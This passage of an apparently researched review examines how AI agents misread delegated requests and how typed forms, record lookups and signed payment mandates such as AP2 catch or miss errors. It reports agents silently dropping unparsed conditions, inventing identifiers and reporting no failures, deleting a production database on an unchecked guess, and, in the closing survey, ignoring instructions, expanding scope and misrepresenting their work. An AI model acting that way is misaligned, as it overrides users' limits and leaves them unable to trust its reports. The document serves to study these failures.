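Most errors concerned values that the operator had not stated. A model can copy the number from "at least 4 CPU cores", but for "the lowest memory utilization" it has to find the value in the snapshot. The four models from the two most accurate families scored between 0.92 and nearly 1 on stated values, but only 0.69 to 0.74 on values from the snapshot. In one case, a model chose the right machine but entered its storage use, 18%, as its memory use, which was about 34%. The entry had the right form and a plausible value, so only a comparison with the network's records would have exposed the mistake.

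The dataset also contained 195 requests that a model should reject because they were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or impossible to support. The best set-up rejected 191 of them, but across all models and prompts, 43% of the answers to such requests contained targets. Most often the model entered a single target for where to run the service, keeping the part of the request it could interpret and silently dropping the rest. An operator who saw only the completed form could not tell that anything was missing, because the form has no field for what the model could not interpret.

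Ahmed and colleagues then had another model rephrase the requests the way busy people write, with background remarks, reordered conditions or typing errors. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Accuracy in translating valid requests usually fell by less. Larger models might cope better, but the pattern is worrying because a delegator might send a garbled request surrounded by polite, ordinary sentences. The dataset also supplied the correct targets, so the study doesn't show whether operators would have noticed the errors.

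### Who can tell that a specification is wrong

Councilman and colleagues argue that the user has to check the specification, because nobody else knows what the user meant. They describe this as inherent in the problem, not a design choice. But formal notation makes the specification easier for software to check and harder for most users to read.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can interpret formal specifications, which researchers often call "interpretable". It identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about *temporal logic*, a family of notations for expressing conditions over time, such as that something must always hold or must happen before a deadline. None of the 25 had tested the claim on readers other than their own authors.

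Siu and colleagues showed 62 people a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether the specification was impossible to satisfy or allowed the team to lose. Their task was close to a delegator's, because they knew the goal and had to judge whether the specification guaranteed it.

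On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to be right about half the time. The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a check is supposed to catch. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

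The game was new to everyone, and reasoning about every possible plan is harder than reading a limit on a fare. The result is therefore strong evidence against asking users to approve temporal logic, but weaker evidence against typed forms with a few familiar values. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found common misconceptions about basic terms even among students and researchers who had learned temporal logic. A verifier can't catch these misconceptions because it applies the specification as written, even if the user misunderstood it.

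Readers' opinions of a specification are a poor substitute for such tests. In *SpecSyn* (2026), people who had learned a verification tool in their courses rated specifications for 14 functions, and they rated those written by the paper's system about as highly as the reference versions. This suggests the generated specifications were readable, but the reviewers of the common-elements specification had also thought it strong.

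### Translating back and showing examples

One reply to the objection is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. Siu and colleagues tested this by showing participants some specifications as English text, with each condition on its own line. Participants preferred the text to the formulas but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were apparently not the main obstacle. Readers of the English version still had to work out what the conditions allowed together.

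A translation can also hide the error. A language model might summarise the faulty common-elements specification as "the result contains the elements that both lists share", which matches the user's request but not the specification. A literal translation would be "everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing in the result appears twice". This is accurate, but the reader has to notice that it doesn't require the result to include every shared element.

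Councilman and colleagues avoid a separate translation by making the specification resemble English. In their system, Astrogator, the instruction to copy a file must state whether each location is on the remote computer or the controller, so the user can see which of the three readings the system has adopted. The language also uses plain names for software, such as "numpy", and a trusted database supplies the exact package name for each operating system. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Those figures measure how well it checks a program against the specification, not whether users would spot a wrong specification. The evaluation also accepted any program that satisfied the specification, without asking a user about the choices the specification left open.

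Another reply is to show people what the specification permits. Few would see the flaw in the one-way implication, but almost anyone could answer "For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], would an empty list be acceptable?" Lahiri's completeness check already produces such questions, since every altered output that the specification wrongly accepts is an example worth showing. TiCoder's results suggest that people can answer them. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that its participants did better at judging whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. But those participants had more training and chose between two answers instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using single cases. Even they found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

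Examples work less well when it is unclear what a successful result looks like. Councilman and colleagues mention a test that tries to load the numpy software in Python to check whether it is installed. The test can pass without numpy installed if the current folder contains a file with the same name. A standing instruction also needs a general rule, and a few approved examples can't guarantee that the agent has the right one.

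Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking users to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, to counteract the tendency to say yes. The alternatives could come from translating the same request twice and having a program compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) made this comparison, without users, on the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials. GPT-4.1 mini translated each text twice, once instructed to keep to its wording and once to infer what it implied. The two versions agreed in 59.3% of the documents that allowed a comparison, and in 26.4% they set incompatible limits for the same quantity.

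The disagreements identify documents in which a literal and a freer reading would admit different patients, and someone could ask a doctor about exactly those limits. Their frequency is not an error rate, because the two instructions differed. Agreement is less informative. In an earlier version of Maji's experiment, the two translators agreed at once in 50 of 52 documents because both worked from one list of facts already extracted from the text, and neither had interpreted the text for itself. Models that read the text separately can still make the same mistake, as the six models did with the copied file.

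## Tying names and values in a request to verified records

A typed field can hold a value that has the right form but describes the wrong thing. For example, one model entered a storage figure as a machine's memory use. Software can catch some of these mistakes by looking the value up. *Grounding in records* means replacing a name or value in the request with an entry from a trusted data source, such as a calendar, a staff directory or a customer database. This differs from Clark and Brennan's "grounding", which happens between people. Once the agent has replaced "Alex" with a specific directory entry, the delegator can check whether the agent chose the right Alex.

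### From a name to an identifier

Suppose a user tells an agent to "email Alex about the launch". *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes a check that runs after the agent chooses a tool and before it uses it. Each tool has a list of the things it acts on. An email tool, for example, needs a recipient and may also take a thread and an attachment. The agent finds the words in the request that refer to these things, then searches the user's contacts, recent messages and company directory for everyone "Alex" could mean. The search should be broad, because the agent can't ask about a candidate it never found.

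The agent then scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. It accepts the best candidate, *e*₁, only if

*s*(*e*₁) > *τ* and *s*(*e*₁) − *s*(*e*₂) > *δ*,

where *e*₂ is the runner-up, *τ* is the lowest acceptable score and *δ* is the smallest acceptable lead. Take *τ* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.2. Alex Chen, with a score of 0.85, passes the first condition, but if Alex Kumar has 0.80 the lead is too small. The agent should then ask whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. If it only asked "Which Alex?", the user might not realise that there was more than one. If the search finds nobody, the agent should stop. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with company databases, recommends this whenever no record that the user has permission to see fits the request.

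When one candidate is clearly the best match, the agent stores that person's identifier and the evidence for the choice, and shows the user a readable label, such as "Alex Chen, launch team". Just before sending the email, it looks up the record again in case Chen has changed jobs.

An agent with long-term memory has a further reason not to choose a match too early. In one family's data, "mom" may mean the user's mother or their mother-in-law. *Time and Space* (2026), a memory design for personal agents, keeps both candidates until other evidence shows which is meant, because a wrong link looks exactly like a right one once the agent has stored it. A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" wouldn't settle the question, since the user might write that on a payment to either woman.

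### The dashboard request

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who has a customer review the next day. She asks her company's assistant, "Can you get me view access to the Acme usage dashboard?" The writer, Vivek Vuppala, develops AI products for businesses. The case grew out of a test in which an agent tried to grant someone access instead of filing a request for it. In his design, the details of the request come from several places.

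| What the agent has to establish | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | Emily's sign-in |
| Which account in the analytics application is hers | A trusted link between her company identity and that account |
| Which dashboard she means | A catalog of the dashboards she may know about; if two match, she chooses |
| Whether she may request access | A policy check that she works on the Acme account and can ask for viewing access |
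| Whether this is the request she wants to make | Emily, who sees exactly what the agent will submit and confirms it |

The system then records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The record doesn't permit the agent to grant access. When Emily adds that the dashboard's owner is out and asks the agent to "just give me access", the agent tries, and the application refuses. A different dashboard or a higher level of access would need a new confirmation.

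The confirmation also shows Emily that the agent will only file a request, which somebody still has to approve. This wasn't clear from her own sentence. She wanted to see the figures before tomorrow, so she can start looking for another approver now instead of finding out about the approval step in the morning.

Some facts may have changed by the time an approver signs off, so the service that grants access checks again that Emily is eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has moved off the Acme account, the service pauses. After the service grants access, the agent checks whether Emily's own account can open the dashboard, because a missing licence could still block her.

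### Invented values and wrong ones

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent about defects at a simulated factory's bonding station. The agent searched the database for "BOND-1", a plausible name it had made up, instead of the station's identifier, S4. The search found nothing, so the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures, although it had the worst record on the line.

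Chethan then asked one model, Qwen3-32B, 72 routine questions about six simulated workplaces. When the identifier fields accepted any text, the model invented an identifier in 31 cases (43%). When the fields offered a list of valid identifiers, it invented none. The system also attached background information to each identifier, but Chethan acknowledges that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the errors. Chethan writes that 27 of the invented identifiers led to empty results, which the agent took to mean that there were no data or no problems. However, the paper's table lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions.

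In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, with prompts written to provoke agents into calling tools that did not exist. The agents did so 34 times when they wrote commands as free text and three times when the interface required a fixed format. These counts show the effect of the interface, but not how often agents invent tools in ordinary work, because the prompts were meant to cause errors.

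A list of valid values doesn't help the agent pick the right one. Babu and Indukuri gave five models 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. The models chose the right tool every time, but when they had to act without asking, they acted on the wrong person, file or event in 26.0% of runs. Showing them a set of retrieved candidates didn't change that rate.

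The 26% is 78 of 300 runs. In 25 of those 78, the request did not single out one target, so anything the model did counted as an error. Many of the others concerned calendar events, where all five models chose a different event from the researchers' in every run. When five models agree like that, the request may have been less clear than the researchers thought.

Agents that had to meet a confidence condition before acting never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 31.7% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for agents without the condition. They correctly stopped in all 25 runs with no identifiable target, but they also stopped in 180 of the 275 runs that had one. Agents without the condition got 222 of those 275 right. The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible candidate. A user would probably consider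 more of the questions unnecessary.

Database researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. To turn a question into SQL, a model has to match the user's words to the right tables and columns (*schema linking*) and to the entries stored in them, which *DIVER* (2026) calls *value linking*. *LinkAlign* (2025) tested 500 questions with the model searching many databases instead of one, and attributed more than 60% of the failures to schema linking. Value linking can fail the way the search for BOND-1 did. In an example from *SERL-SQL* (2026), the model searched for the user's word, but the database stored a code for it.

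Agents are poor at noticing these errors afterwards. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), choosing the wrong tool reduced task success by less than 8%, because most agents soon switched to another. Giving a tool a wrong value reduced task success by more than 12% in most cases. The agents trusted the result and carried on, and larger models were hardly better at recovering. Wrong values are hard to notice because they often produce an ordinary-looking answer to a different question.

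### Which sources count, and for how long

Looking up a value helps only if the source is *admissible*, meaning that the agent may rely on it for this purpose. The agent needs to know which sources are admissible, how recent an entry must be, and which source prevails when two disagree. A typed contract like Armesto and Kolb's can list all this, but the list can be incomplete. For example, none of the sources in their sample contract for rebooking a trip would contain the new time of the meeting.

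Companies often record the same fact in two places. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this, using a fictional company's data. They ran six models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in two agent programs each and asked every question three times, for 36 runs per question. In one question, two sales systems listed different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one system named the other as the system of record. The agents answered correctly in seven of the 36 runs, including all six with Claude Fable 5.1.

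Two other questions had no field showing which source prevails. One involved an old list of planned engineering work that nobody had updated since a newer list replaced it. The other involved several versions of a renewal offer, only one of which was still valid on the day the customer signed. The agents answered these questions correctly in one run out of 72. The two strongest models made fewer searches here than on the other questions and never declined to answer, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the models found a plausible record and stopped. The numbers are rough at best because the benchmark covers one company and has one question of each kind. The researchers also work for Eon, which built the benchmark. Still, Claude Fable 5.1 did far better when a field identified the source that prevails, and a company can add such a field with little effort.

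An authentic record can also be out of date. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) give the example of an assistant that remembers a 9:30 meeting with Alex after it has been moved to 10:45. They tested an assistant's memory with 1,200 queries. When the memory kept every version of a fact without marking which was current, 70.3% of the prompts it prepared for the model contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. None did when each new value replaced the old one. The researchers deliberately revised most of the facts, so the 70.3% rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

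The replacement method depends on recognising that a new message updates an old fact. When the software missed 5% of the updates, 10% of the prompts contained outdated values. No memory can replace a value without receiving information about the change. Even with perfect updating, 12% of the prompts included a current fact about another person with the same first name.

How old a record may be depends on how quickly the fact changes. If changes come at random, at an average rate *λ*, the probability that a record is out of date after time *t* is

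1 − e^(−*λt*).

A fare that changes every two hours on average has about a 12% chance of changing within 15 minutes. An employee's team, if it changes every two years on average, has about a 0.14% chance of changing within a day. This probability can replace *p* in the rule for when to ask a question, with *c* set for a lookup instead of a question. Because *c* is usually far smaller for a lookup, the agent should nearly always check the record again before any action that matters.

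Agents may not judge this well by themselves. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations, on subjects ranging from archives to stock prices, in which a user returns after a short, medium or long gap with a question about something the agent has already looked up. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. Even with a time stamp on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with those judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary software repeat the lookup, as the access service does for Emily.

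### When the verified record is the wrong one

All these checks can succeed while the agent acts on a record the user did not mean. Iyer states formally that a checker with only the list of tools and their permitted inputs must accept every valid call, even one to the wrong tool, because only the user's intent distinguishes it from the right one. The same applies to records. For example, *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a rule that everything named in an agent's final answer must have appeared in an earlier tool result. This rule would flag a made-up name but accept either Alex, because both are in the directory.

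Emily's request could go wrong if the company has two Acme usage dashboards, one for live customers and one for trial accounts, and the catalog hides the live one because she isn't yet cleared to know about it. The agent finds only the trial dashboard, so it sees no reason to ask which one she means. That dashboard exists, its entry is current, and Emily is eligible to view it, but she needs the live one for tomorrow's review.

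Whether she notices depends on what the confirmation shows her.

| Confirmation | What Emily can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "View access to dashboard 48213" | Nothing, unless she knows the numbers |
| "View access to the Acme usage dashboard" | Nothing, because these are her own words and they fit both dashboards |
| "View access to 'Acme usage: trial accounts' (dashboard 48213)" | That the agent has found the wrong dashboard |

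The record's number looks the most precise, and the software needs it, but it makes a wrong choice look settled. The agent has to take the description from the record, because describing the record in the user's words only repeats the request. The description should also include whatever distinguishes this record from similar ones. Even a correct identifier may need a description to be understood. In Chethan's simulations, S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft factory and a tablet press in the drug factory.

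The same goes for categories. In Gauzza's *Getting to the Heart of the Ask*, a post about designing assistants, a user asks for "all the bugs" from recent days, and the assistant searches a work-tracking system for items of type "Issue". That type exists, and the post presents the match as a success. But if a team also files customer complaints as issues, the user will get a longer list than they wanted. If the assistant told the user it had searched for "Issue" instead of "bugs", the user could object.

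An agent can do a lot of damage with a valid identifier when nobody sees what it refers to. PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, lost its live database when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a storage volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the explanation that the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent gave him. In it, the agent says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and did not check whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". Like the apology in the deleted-inbox case, this account is weak evidence, and the mistake had other causes, including an access token with far more power than Crane knew. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the request contained no name to look up. But the ID was valid, and according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production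 environment after acting autonomously*, the hosting service deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. A prompt that described the volume as the live customer database and its backups would have been much harder to misread than one that gave only the ID, which would have been easy to approve.

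## Signed records of what the user authorized

Emily's dashboard request stayed inside one company, which could keep its own record of what she had confirmed, but a purchase also involves a shop, a bank and a card network. They don't see the user's conversation with the agent, yet they have to work out what the user agreed to if the user disputes the charge. Payment companies have therefore designed *mandates*, signed data records of what a user authorized an agent to buy or pay.

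The signature on a mandate is a number that software computes from the record and a secret key, usually one stored on the user's device. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key approved this exact record, but not that they read it or that it describes what they wanted.

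Google published the most developed scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Any shop, bank or agent developer can adopt its rules.

### The "cool red shoes" record

In the first version, v0.1, if the user is there to approve the purchase, the merchant draws up a Cart Mandate with the exact products, price and delivery address, and the user signs it. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, for instance when a pair of shoes drops below $100, there is no cart yet, so the agent writes an Intent Mandate, which the user signs before leaving.

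According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the Intent Mandate contains the agent's natural-language understanding of the user's prompt, which the specification calls "Prompt Playback". Before acting, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it is supposed to buy, and the user approves this with a fingerprint or a similar check. The protocol keeps the restatement as evidence.

The developer documentation for AP2 gives a sample Intent Mandate with six fields.

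| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| user_cart_confirmation_required | false | The agent may buy without showing the user the final cart |
| natural_language_description | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | The agent's account of the request |
| merchants | null | The record names no shop |
| skus | null | The record names no product codes |
| required_refundability | true | The purchase must be refundable |
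| intent_expiry | 16 September 2025, 15:00 UTC | The agent's authority ends then |

The expiry time and the refund condition are clear. The description is much weaker, since it could be a copy of the user's sentence. It doesn't give the size or show what the agent takes "cool" to mean, and the record has no price field. The user couldn't tell from the record whether the agent was looking for $60 running shoes or $600 evening shoes. The sample illustrates the format, and a good agent could write "red canvas trainers, women's size 7, under $100" in the same field, but v0.1 doesn't require that much detail.

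Fields the user leaves empty are also a problem. *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)* (ArthurChiao, 2025) reproduces the instructions for the shopping agent in a public demonstration of the protocol. If the user has named no merchant, the agent's summary must show "Any", so a user who never thought about merchants confirms that all of them are acceptable. The instructions also allow the agent to make "reasonable assumptions" in the first draft because the user will see the mandate and confirm it, but the summary doesn't mark which entries are assumptions.

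The same instructions forbid the agent to put anything the user said about price into the mandate, which the merchant will see. In the run that ArthurChiao logged, the description was "espresso coffee maker", and the merchant's agent offered machines at $89.99, $249 and $599.99. This did no harm, because the user was present and the agent had instructions to filter the offers by price and let the user choose. If the user had been away, the signed record would not have ruled out the most expensive machine.

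The merchant can also interpret the request. In an example from AP2, a user wants two tickets to a concert in Las Vegas, for at most $1,000 and as close to the main stage as possible. The merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify. It can ask the user to come back and choose, or it can supply the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. Supplying the cheapest changes the request, because the user asked for the closest seats. The protocol lets the merchant decide which to do, and the merchant may weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. Version 0.1 of AP2 postponed support for purchases made while the user is absent.

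### Open and closed mandates

Version 0.2 replaced the Cart and Intent Mandates in 2026. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with what, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

Each mandate can be closed, authorizing one specific transaction, or open, setting conditions for a transaction that doesn't exist yet. Users sign the closed mandates themselves if they are present. If they will be away, they sign open mandates beforehand, and when the agent finds something suitable, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents both sets.

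The user signs mandates on a *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app, which displays them and asks for consent. The trusted surface must not rely on a language model. The checks on a mandate must also run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. If the code doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase. The user's open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" from the shop Demo Merchant, for no more than $200, within an hour. The agent finds the shoes there for $199 and signs the closed mandates. The merchant's software checks the product and the shop, and the payment companies' software checks the amount and the payee. All of these match, so the sale goes ahead, though it would not have at $201.

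A condition can also list alternatives. One example requires a pair of shoes, either "Red Style" or "Blue Style", and a pair of socks called "The Best Socks". The software would reject a cart with both pairs of shoes, or with shoes and no socks.

No program could apply a condition such as "cool". Under v0.2, an agent that uses a product list has to decide which shoes count as cool before the user signs, and the user can review the list. Someone who wanted red shoes and sees "Blue Style" on the list can refuse to sign. This improves what the user can check, though the list can't include shoes that go on sale next week. Conditions are also optional, so an agent can still propose a mandate that lets it make most of the choices.

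Even exact fields can be misread. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example of a price range sets the maximum at 100.50, presumably meaning $100.50. Software that followed the definition literally would either reject the value or set the limit at about one dollar.

### What became of the agent's own account

The mandate formats in AP2 v0.2 list products, shops, amounts and dates, but have no field for the agent's understanding of the prompt. The v0.2 overview still requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it is expected to buy, and the user to approve this, as in the earlier version. This playback is no longer a listed part of the signed record, but developers may add their own fields, so a product could still include it.

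Privacy may have been one reason for the change, since the merchant received the natural-language description in v0.1 and the protocol aims to protect what users tell their agents. But suppose the agent tells a user "I'll look for red running shoes" and then lists dress shoes in the mandate. If the user signs, the record contains the dress shoes but not the agent's sentence, which would have shown the mismatch.

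The agent assembles the mandates after working out what the user wants. The AP2 specification states that how the agent works this out "is outside of the scope of this specification". That is reasonable for a payment protocol, which can't prescribe how a language model should understand English, but it means that the signature protects the record and not the interpretation that produced it. If the agent turns "red shoes" into the product code for a blue pair, every later check will enforce the blue pair.

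AP2's FAQ goes further, citing the user-signed Checkout Mandate as protection against an agent that "hallucinates" and makes an incorrect purchase. A mandate for red shoes protects the user if the agent later tries to buy a television, but it can't protect them from a mistake that is already in the mandate.

The protocol assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message takes control of an agent, and it treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker. Yet the agent writes the mandate, so the main defence against a bad mandate is the user's check of it on the trusted surface.

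The strength of this defence depends on what the trusted surface displays. In the gold-sneaker example, the product code ends in "womens_9_0", but the title in the open mandate is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A user who saw only the title couldn't check the size. The merchant's software compares only the code, so it wouldn't detect that the agent had attached the title of a red shoe to the code of a blue one. As with Emily's dashboard, displaying the shop's own catalog description would help with both problems.

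In another example, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates. The text describes the sale of one Adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150, and the mandates authorize a payment of $150 to the same merchant. If a trusted surface displayed such text without comparing it with the mandates, the user could see one purchase and sign for another.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

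In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, another design for a signed record of what a user authorized an agent to do. The name echoes a principle from the first version of AP2, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". It somewhat overstates what this kind of record can do, since software can verify the authorization but not the intent.

Both designs have since gone to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. As of August 2026, AP2's documentation was still at v0.2, with further work assigned to FIDO's technical working groups on agentic authentication and payments. Those groups could still restore the agent's own account of the request as a standard field, perhaps readable by the user and an adjudicator but not by the merchant.

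### Substituted payees and misread ones

The limits of a signed record also apply outside shopping. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify a general check for high-risk actions by agents, such as bank transfers and changes to a company's servers. The check compares the exact action the agent is about to take with a structured record of what the user wants, the applicable policies and current evidence. If everything matches, the agent can receive a permit for that one action. If the action or the circumstances change in a relevant way, the agent is refused or needs a new decision.

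Wu and colleagues' check establishes that the action is consistent with the recorded intent. It does not establish, and they do not claim, that the record correctly represents what the person had in mind.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay the Harbour invoice, $480". The user means Harbour Plumbing, which has just fixed a pipe. The list of payees also contains Harbour Supplies, which sold the user a tap last year. Both are genuine businesses with valid account numbers, so looking them up doesn't show which one the user meant. The software compares the payee in the approved record with the payee in the final payment.

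| Payee the user meant | Payee in the approved record | Payee in the final payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | Plumbing | Plumbing | The right business gets the money |
| Plumbing | Plumbing | Supplies | The software blocks the payment |
| Plumbing | Supplies | Supplies | The wrong business gets the money |
| Plumbing | Supplies | Plumbing | The software blocks a payment the user wanted |

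In the second row, an attacker or a faulty program has changed the payee after approval, and the check catches the change. In the third row, the agent misread the request before writing the record, so the record and the payment agree, and a stronger signature wouldn't change that. The last row shows another drawback. An agent that notices its own misreading can't correct the payment without going back to the user. This restriction is usually worthwhile, because the software can't distinguish an honest correction from a theft.

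How much the check helps depends on which kind of error is more common. Let *q* be the probability that the agent misreads the payee and the user approves the record anyway, and *s* the probability that something later substitutes a different, wrong payee, independently of the first error. Without the check, the probability of a wrong payment is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. With a check that blocks every substitution, it is *q*(1 − *s*). In an invented example where *q* is 2% and *s* is 0.1%, the check reduces the probability only from about 2.1% to 2.0%. If *s* is instead 5%, the check reduces it from 6.9% to 1.9%. A payment network worried about fraud and a user worried about misreadings could therefore disagree about the value of the same mandate.

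The check also has to cover every way of making the payment. An agent that can use a card number saved in the browser could pay without presenting a record. Wu and colleagues leave this to whoever installs the system. They tested a small implementation for bank transfers with 34 prepared cases and 15 checks of how permits change over time, and all gave the specified results. In each of another 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permit arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. These tests show that programmers can implement the rules, but they weren't meant to measure how often the records match what people want.

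### Who pays for the wrong shoes

The first version of AP2 describes two ways an agent can pick the wrong item. In one, the agent puts blue shoes in the cart instead of red ones and the user approves the cart. In the other, the agent buys something that violates the signed Intent Mandate while the user is away. The specification's table of such cases lists only the evidence for each, not who pays, although it is introduced as an outline of how liability could be allocated. The table is also not binding, because each payment network sets its own rules.

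Under the protocol's principles, responsibility should stay close to existing rules, follow the signed evidence, and nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the bank that issued the card. The agent should be responsible only if a decision that the transaction depended on was wrong. The likely consequences are listed below, but the last column is inferred from the evidence and is not part of the protocol.

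| What happened | What the records contain | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a cart with blue shoes | A signed cart listing blue shoes | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The mandate allowed only red shoes and the agent bought blue ones | A mandate and a purchase that conflict | Not the user; the network's rules decide among the others |
| The agent misread the request, and the mandate the user signed allowed blue shoes | A mandate and a purchase that agree | Probably the user, although they never saw the final cart |

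Version 0.2 strengthens the user's position in the second case. The merchant must check the conditions in the Checkout Mandate before completing a sale, so a merchant who sold blue shoes when the mandate specified red has skipped a required step. That would be a natural reason to make the merchant pay, although v0.2 does not cover how disputes are handled.

AP2's table omits the third case, which is the one a misreading produces. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a $380 direct flight to Denver International Airport when the user meant a regional airport. The purchase is within every limit the user signed, so the records support the charge even though the user didn't want the ticket. A standing mandate can repeat such a mistake. The documentation's example of a recurring payment allows one payment a month, up to twelve in total, so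 a single misreading at the start could lead to twelve unwanted charges.

Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. Worldpay processes payments and sells tools for detecting agents, so it benefits when merchants worry about liability, but its description fits AP2's documents. *ADRP* is one vendor's draft protocol for disputes between agents, not an adopted standard. In it, Stone (2026) objects to treating a valid cryptographic proof as proof that the other side kept its part of the contract.

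### Signing what one could not check

There is a good argument for holding users to what they sign. A shop that delivers exactly what a signed mandate describes has done nothing wrong and can't know that the customer told the agent something else. If shops had to pay for agents' misreadings, many would refuse to deal with agents. A user who asked for red shoes but approved a clear picture of blue ones was also in the best position to notice the mistake.

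The argument is much weaker if the user couldn't have noticed the mistake. In the sneaker example, the user who saw a title without a size still signed a record whose product code specified a women's 9. If she wears a 7, the record proves that she authorized the wrong shoes, but she had no practical chance to object. The specification makes the trusted surface responsible for getting "informed user consent". Its requirements cover displaying the mandate, authenticating the user and creating the signature, but not testing whether users understand what they see. People who frequently approve such screens may also stop reading them.

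Under AP2, the signature may not come from the user's own key. The agent's provider can instead run the trusted surface, ask for the user's consent and sign with its own key. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing the key. But if the agent misreads a request and the user disputes the result, the evidence that the user approved it would still come from the agent's provider.

A fairer rule would hold responsible whoever could most easily have caught the mistake. The user could have caught the blue shoes in a cart that showed them clearly, while the agent's provider, which controls how the agent describes products, could have caught the missing size. Applying this rule would require a record of what the screen displayed as well as what the user signed. The shop is innocent in both cases, and a network could still pay it and recover the money from the provider.

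For many purchases, a refund would settle the matter without an argument about blame. The "cool red shoes" mandate required that the purchase be refundable (required_refundability was set to true), but none of the conditions defined in v0.2 requires this. The sample checkout includes a 30-day return policy, but a user who wants to require one for purchases made while they are away needs a developer to add a new type of condition.

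## What people notice when they check an interpretation

A user who signs a mandate for the wrong shoes has usually had a chance to see the mistake. For a delegator to catch a misreading, the restatement has to expose it and the delegator has to notice it, so the chance of catching it is a product:

P(caught) = P(exposed) × P(noticed, if exposed).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that restatements expose 60% of misreadings and delegators notice half of those, so they catch 30% of all misreadings. Raising one of these rates can lower the other. If a designer adds detail until restatements expose 90% of misreadings, but delegators skim the longer text and notice only 30% of those, they catch 27%.

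Marked assumptions, typed forms and descriptions taken from records mainly raise the first factor. The second depends on how people read. It can be high when the check is small and concrete, as it was for the programmers who judged TiCoder's proposed tests, but most restatements take more effort to check.

### The failures users expect to miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong from the delegator's side. They collected 163,487 posts, skewed towards coding, from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used them to build MANDATE, a list of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. They then used a language model to search all the posts, and it found 6,623 instances of these failures in 4,367 posts. When checked against a sample labelled by humans, about 95% of the failures the model marked were correct, but it missed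 about a third of those present.

The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was that the agent kept running without making progress. Several other complaints were about how the agent understood the task or its limits.

| Category | What the agent did | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
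| Execution misrepresentation | Gave a false account of what it had done | 10.3% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Planned work the user did not expect | 1.8% |
| Over-escalation | Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

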